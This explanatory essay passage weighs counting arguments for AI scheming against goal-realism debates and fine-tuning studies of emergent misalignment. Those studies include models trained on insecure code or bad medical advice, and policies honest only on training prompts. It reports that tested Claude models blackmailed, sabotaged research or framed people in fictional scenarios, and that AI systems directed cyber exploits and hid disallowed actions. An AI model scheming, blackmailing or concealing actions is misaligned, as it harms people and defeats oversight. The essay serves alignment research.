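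Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal rule for deciding when a system has a goal at all. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. In one, the system is an agent pursuing some reward R, and the probability of the path is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the probability given to each possible goal in advance. In the other, it is a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the system still earns little reward, it has misgeneralized its goal.

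They tried this on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a system that kept heading for a target's old position. It assigned a probability of about 0.07 to a system that had memorized a route and moved at random when it started anywhere else. The method could thus distinguish a system pursuing the wrong goal from one that had lost its ability to navigate.

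But to do the calculation they had to choose η, and they made it uniform over the squares, which applies the principle of indifference to goals. This did no harm here, because there were at most about 400 squares, and even a short path towards one of them is strong enough evidence to outweigh a factor of 400. The choice of η becomes decisive when different goals lead to the same path, as Byrnes expects to happen with schemers in training. Langosco and colleagues write that it is generally hard to define a useful distribution over goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical for complex environments.

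*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares this distortion to a map projection. The distortion is a problem for anyone who infers a probability from a list of goals, whether the list makes schemers look common or rare.

The measure reading still applies to goals. Once someone has fixed D, the weights of functions completely determine the weights of goals. Until then, the calculation is unfinished, and evidence about accurate and inaccurate functions can't replace the missing step. Accuracy on a test set was an easy D to agree on, but nobody has an equally clear one for scheming.

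### Goal slots and Huemer's rule

Belrose and Pope reply that the network may not contain a separate layer at all. They start from a picture that Carlsmith describes, in which a model has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". If we change the contents of the slot, the engine immediately works towards the new goal. They call the view that goals are more basic than behaviour "goal realism". On the opposing view, goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and a goal is people's short description of the resulting behaviour.

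The difference matters because of a rule that the philosopher Michael Huemer proposed to save the principle of indifference from its paradoxes. In one such paradox, from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's sides are below 1 centimetre is one half. If all volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, the chance is one in eight. Huemer's rule is to apply indifference to whichever quantity explains the other. If the machine cuts to a length, the length explains the volume, so the chance is one half.

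Suppose the contents of a goal slot explain everything a model does. Huemer's rule would then allow us to spread probability evenly over goals but not over input-output functions, so the argument for scheming would survive even though the parody about overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it, and they argue against goal realism to rule out this defense.

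Even if goal slots exist, counting goals isn't legitimate. A network's parameters explain both its function and any goal slot it contains, and the starting parameters, the data and the training procedure explain the final parameters. Following Huemer's rule all the way down therefore leads to the starting parameters. Engineers have specified the distribution of those, so we don't need indifference. This gives the measure reading again, for goals as well as functions.

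Belrose and Pope doubt that goal slots exist, partly for practical reasons. They quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating the goal from the engine is inefficient, because the engine has to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case another goal needs it. A network can do better at one task by building the goal into all its machinery. This argument is plausible for an agent that plays a single game, but less convincing for an assistant trained to pursue whatever aim a user types in, since the assistant needs flexible machinery anyway. Having that machinery doesn't mean the assistant also has a slot for a hidden aim of its own.

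They also argue that even an explicit inner goal might not govern what a system does. For example, a hospital planner might get N possible plans from a language model and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is enormous, the planner will pick a plan that exploits quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than one that prevents lawsuits by blackmailing administrators.

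CoinRun offers some evidence for this. The agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet when the wall was permeable, the actor moved past this highly valued spot, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. But the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates during play, since they serve only to train it. A system that searched for plans and used such estimates to compare them would depend on them far more.

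### Whether behaviour comes first

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope give a more philosophical reason for putting behaviour first. They argue that a system's goal can't change unless what it would do in some possible situation also changes. A supposed change of goal that left behaviour the same in every situation would have no practical consequences. Goals therefore depend on behaviour, which suggests that behaviour is more basic. They acknowledge that the argument isn't airtight.

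We can accept the premise without accepting the conclusion. Changing a thermostat's setting from 18 to 22 degrees always changes what it does at 20 degrees, so its complete table of responses fixes its setting. But the setting is still a real part of the device, and it explains when the heating comes on. Whether a neural network has anything like that setting is an empirical question, and this kind of dependence doesn't answer it.

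The premise also supports Belrose and Pope's assumption that evidence about functions is relevant to scheming. An input-output function covers every possible input, including those from which a schemer would conclude that it could safely act, so a schemer and an honest model have different functions even if their outputs in training are identical. This gives developers little reassurance, however, because "some possible situation" may be one that they can't reproduce in a test or that they recognize only afterwards.

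Belrose and Pope also argue that goal realism proves too much about evolution. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't make frogs aim at flies rather than at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same number of flies. Alex Rosenberg replied that there is no precise inner target for selection to get right. Belrose and Pope agree, and conclude that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They argue that such systems have the right goals for practical purposes.

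That conclusion holds only while the likely situations stay the same. A frog in a laboratory full of black pellets will snap at them, and then it matters in practice which description was right. Langosco and colleagues give the example of humans, who care about things like food and love more than about having as many descendants as possible. One commenter on the essay pointed to fertility rates of 0.78 in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Reductionists can describe all of this in terms of behaviour, but we can't predict how behaviour will extend to new conditions just by calling goals a summary of it. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns will prevail far from the training data.

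In a reply on 28 February 2024, Carlsmith defends the idea of goals with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that aim and how the flight achieves it. He argues that an explanation that left out this representation would miss something. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a very thin sense. But if they reason about explicit aims as strategically as people do, he thinks they have goals in a fairly substantial sense.

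Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the keys-and-chests task in 2019, raised a similar objection the same day in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He thought the counting argument was weak evidence for scheming, but he expected people to build AI systems that have goals in the ordinary sense, including some unintended ones. Belrose replied that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some systems will be well described as having goals.

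The dispute about realism is therefore narrower than it looks, since both sides expect systems that plan towards ends. A reductionist can still worry about a system that habitually conceals its plans, and a realist still has to say how likely training is to produce any particular goal. Carlsmith's flight example shows that explicit goals can explain behaviour, but it gives no reason to treat all the possible destinations as equally likely.

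### What else the argument would rule out

In the later exchange in the essay's comments, a critic of counting arguments quoted the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The site explains that an AI might aim at something other than what its training rewarded because "there are many ways to perform well in training." The critic saw this as the kind of argument Belrose and Pope had attacked, and offered CoinRun as evidence against it. When coins were moved in a few percent of levels, the agents could have learned a bizarre rule that matched those levels and failed everywhere else. There are astronomically many such rules, but they seem more complicated than "get the coin", and the agents didn't learn them.

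The defender of counting repeated that unwanted generalizations have most of the weight under any reasonable measure. This applies even if we only want a system that defers to people, the defender said, because no analysis of how networks learn shows that they will defer. The critic answered that no such analysis shows that networks will classify images or synthesize speech either, yet they do both. The critic thought an argument that would also rule out these successes was a poor way to persuade anyone, but added that superintelligent AI might still kill everyone for other reasons.

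It is a good objection to the sentence on the website, which gives no reason why the many ways to perform well should have most of the weight. The weighted version is harder to dismiss, because the two participants may have had different standards in mind. An image classifier succeeds if it is usually right about pictures like those in its training set. Someone who wants an advanced system to generalize well wants it to behave well in every situation it faces, including ones with no counterpart in training. The original CoinRun agent passed the first kind of test and failed the second. So the successes of deep learning refute a claim that networks hardly ever generalize as intended, but not a claim about what they do when two goals first call for different behaviour. The defender supported that second claim with a judgment about the weights and gave no calculation.

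Another commenter questioned citing successes at all, because researchers worked hard to find methods that avoid overfitting. Their success doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect trouble beforehand, and nobody has yet found such methods for scheming. This objection has some merit, since engineers chose today's architectures partly because they generalize. But in the Guess and Check experiments, even random weights in such an architecture did far better than chance on new digits, so careful training can't fully explain why networks generalize.

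Byrnes gave the critic a more specific reason to discount CoinRun, arguing that its agents are too simple to fake an interest in coins. The critic had been ready to give the essay a "grudging" +9 in a review of past posts, but lowered this to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment. That seems a fair response to CoinRun as evidence about schemers, but it doesn't answer the objection to the bare count. A closer test would use models that know far more about the world than a game-playing agent does, trained on data that fit two generalizations equally well. Researchers can arrange this with language models.

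## Fine-tuned language models: which of two generalizations is favoured

Fine-tuning trains a model a little further, after its main training, on a small, specialized set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant answers programming requests with code that contains security vulnerabilities. A model could fit these examples either by learning to write insecure code and otherwise staying the same, or by becoming harmful in general, with insecure code as one result.

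The models moved some way towards general harmfulness. As well as writing insecure code, they gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were harmful on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the trait spreads, because selected questions tend to be ones that show an effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

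Two controls help to explain the result. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code doesn't cause the misalignment by itself. In the other, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The vulnerabilities were the same, so the difference must come from what the examples suggest about the assistant. It helps a teacher in the control, whereas in the original data it gives flawed code to someone who wanted working code.

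Counting predicts none of these results, as with the moved coins. A uniform draw from all possible patterns of answers would give harmful answers half the time, whether or not the code was for a security course. The actual rate was 6%, and it depended on how the code was framed.

### Forcing a model to learn the narrow disposition

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ask why fine-tuning produces the broad disposition when the narrow one would also fit. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

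They first tried to confine the misalignment to medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. To eliminate the general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice 1:12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. Training minimized

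L = (cross-entropy on bad medical advice) + λ × (KL divergence from the original chat model on other subjects)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, models gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the narrow disposition exists and the model can represent it, just as image classifiers could represent the poisoned solutions that ordinary training avoids.

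A weaker penalty sometimes let the model learn the broad disposition but kept it too weak to show in answers to the general questions. None of those answers were misaligned, but when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made, general misalignment appeared. Someone who tested the model only with questions would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the narrow disposition.

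### Loss, norm and noise

To compare the two dispositions, Soligo and colleagues kept the chat model's own weights fixed and trained three kinds of small addition to one of its 48 layers: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the layer's activations (its intermediate results). A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a larger weight matrix, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

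The norm of such an addition, the square root of the sum of its squared parameters, measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model. Soligo and colleagues multiplied each addition by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice for each factor. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions' loss.

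They also tested how well each solution survives noise, by replacing its parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is a random direction perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this turns the parameters in a new direction without changing their norm. At ε = 0.5, for example, about 87% of the original x remains. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster in all three set-ups.

| Measurement | Broad disposition | Narrow disposition |
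|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
| Lowest training loss after rescaling | lower | higher |
| Norm at the lowest loss | smaller | typically larger |
| Rise in loss under noise | slower | faster |

Finally, Soligo and colleagues took models that had learned the narrow disposition, removed the penalty and continued training, and the models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, but they find this less surprising, since the penalty directly opposes the broad disposition.

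A generally harmful model is better at predicting bad medical advice than a model trained to give bad advice only on medical questions. One hypothesis from the discussion of the post is that the narrow model has to judge whether each question is medical. A question about jaw pain, for instance, could be medical or dental. If the model misjudges one question in a hundred and gives the bad answer to it a probability of only 1 in 10,000, its average loss rises by −ln(0.0001)/100, or about 0.09. A model that gives bad advice on everything avoids this loss. Nobody had tested the hypothesis when it was proposed, and one commenter doubted that models have much trouble telling which questions are medical.

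Another commenter had a simpler explanation. Training with a penalty has two aims, so we should expect it to reach a higher loss than training that aims only to reduce the loss. The narrow model's higher loss could then result from how Soligo and colleagues trained it, and be weak evidence about which disposition is simpler. The same applies to what happened when they removed the penalty, because training then had only the loss to reduce.

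### From these measurements to volume

The norm and noise results are what we would expect if the broad disposition had more volume. Suppose we draw the parameters of the addition from a bell curve centred on zero, with spread σ. The probability density at norm r is then proportional to

e^(−r²/2σ²)

so a solution with a smaller norm lies where the density is higher. If the solution also tolerates more noise, the region of similar solutions around it is probably wider. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its size, and both seem to favour the broad disposition.

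The lower training loss is a different kind of evidence, because it means the two solutions don't fit the data equally well. Even a tiny difference in loss adds up over a whole dataset. If 6,000 answers have 100 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and the loss differs by 0.001 per token, the total difference is 600. The data would then favour the broad solution by a factor of e⁶⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, before we considered volume. To compare volumes, we would have to hold the fit constant.

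Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained one model on one harmful dataset with 29 schedules for the size of the training steps, hoping that some would lead to a rival solution. None of the runs that learned the task well behaved better on general questions at similar or lower training loss. This suggests that a narrow solution that fits equally well is at least hard to reach by ordinary training. But we can't infer from 29 runs starting from the same model how much parameter space such solutions occupy.

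The noise test has similar limits. It covers only the area around individual solutions, but the narrow disposition may have many separate solutions whose total volume is large. It also measures only the loss on medical advice, so it might not detect a narrow model becoming broad under noise. Scherlis and Belrose's calculations also suggest that random directions would miss the few long ones that account for most of a region's volume.

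Fine-tuning starts from an existing chat model instead of random weights, so the norm measures distance from that model. Training may produce a disposition close to the chat model because SGD reaches it first, even if that disposition has little volume. The experiment is therefore at least as relevant to Carlsmith's argument, that training may settle on the nearest goal that gets high reward, as it is to volume.

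### How broad the broad disposition is

A model that gives misaligned answers to 40% of general questions hasn't learned a rule to always do harm. Researchers disagree about whether it has learned one general trait or a looser collection of habits.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports a single trait. It describes a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and are used in fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of harmful data. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. If this is right, pretraining has already built most of the trait and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, which would explain why a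 few thousand examples are enough.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general trait. They fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts from a public chat site. They measured each prompt's distance from the centre of the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. Another language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human scores, so individual scores are noisy.

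The format of the training data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks whose code contained the same advice, and reformatted other datasets similarly. This reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

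The two sets of findings may be compatible, since datasets in similar formats did share a direction. But they make it risky to infer a stable inner goal from a few harmful answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, differences in answer length largely explained why a handful of good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

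### Teaching good dispositions

If broad dispositions were always easier to learn than narrow ones, a few examples of good behaviour should also make a model good in general. Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took these harmful actions in 22% of cases on average.

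They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. More examples of this kind, 85 million tokens in all, lowered it to about 1%. But training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. The examples fitted both "refuse in situations like these" and "behave well in general", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the narrow rule, the opposite of what happened with bad medical advice.

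A dataset less similar to the test generalized better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant faces no temptation itself. Three million tokens of this gave the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the training texts resembled the test.

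It is harder to isolate the model's own bias in these comparisons than in the medical one, because the datasets being compared contain different information. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong excludes some generalizations that a refusal alone would allow. This is useful to developers, who can change which generalization the model learns by changing the examples.

Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, Claude falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude. *Model Spec Midtraining*, which Anthropic published in the same month, likewise found that teaching a model its intended principles before alignment training affects how it generalizes from that training. In both cases, the model's state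 before the final training helps determine which disposition it learns.

AmbiMath, a mathematical test, poses the same problem without involving ethics. Its training examples fit several rules, so a model can have almost no training error and still follow the wrong rule. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes adding a plain-language description of the task as a training signal, which helps select the intended rule.

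Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey argues for studying what happens inside models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, which suggests that developers can't yet reliably predict this from the training examples alone.

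### What this means for schemers

These experiments give Belrose and Pope some support. A model trained on bad medical advice could follow any of countless odd rules on other subjects, but it learns a fairly regular tendency that researchers can partly predict from its earlier activations.

The experiments are evidence against the more optimistic inference that a preference for simple generalizations is a preference for good ones. The coin-game agents had already learned a simple rule that their trainers didn't want. Emergent misalignment is more worrying, because the trait is harmful and the model picks it up from data about a single subject. People who expect schemers can reasonably say that a preference for simplicity won't prevent bad dispositions.

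Emergent misalignment is very different from scheming, though. Betley's and Soligo's models learned from examples of harmful behaviour and gave harmful answers openly. A schemer would behave well in training to serve a later aim. The cover-ups that Lindsey reports are closer to scheming, but concealing an action doesn't require a long-term plan to gain power. None of the fine-tuning experiments produced such a plan from ordinary training, and none estimated the volume of parameter space that schemers occupy.

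The narrow-versus-broad comparison might seem to count against schemers, because a schemer behaves well under some conditions and badly under others, and conditional behaviour was harder to learn than unconditional behaviour. But one commenter on Soligo and colleagues' post noted that some simple personalities produce conditional behaviour by themselves. For example, a model that only tries to score well may cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones, without a separate rule for each case. It is still unknown whether a schemer is more like this model or one with an "if medical" test.

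*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a more direct way to study conditional behaviour. The researchers start with a model that acts as a mixture of policies, each able to respond differently to different kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the policies that earn the most reward on the training prompts, whatever they do on other prompts.

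Suppose 9% of such a mixture is honest everywhere, 1% is honest only on training prompts, and 90% is honest but incompetent. If training removes the incompetent part and rewards the other two equally, their shares become 90% and 10%. The bad policy is then ten times as common as before, although training never favoured it over the policy that is honest everywhere. The outcome depends on the original 9:1 ratio, which the experimenter chooses here but would have to measure in an ordinary pretrained model.
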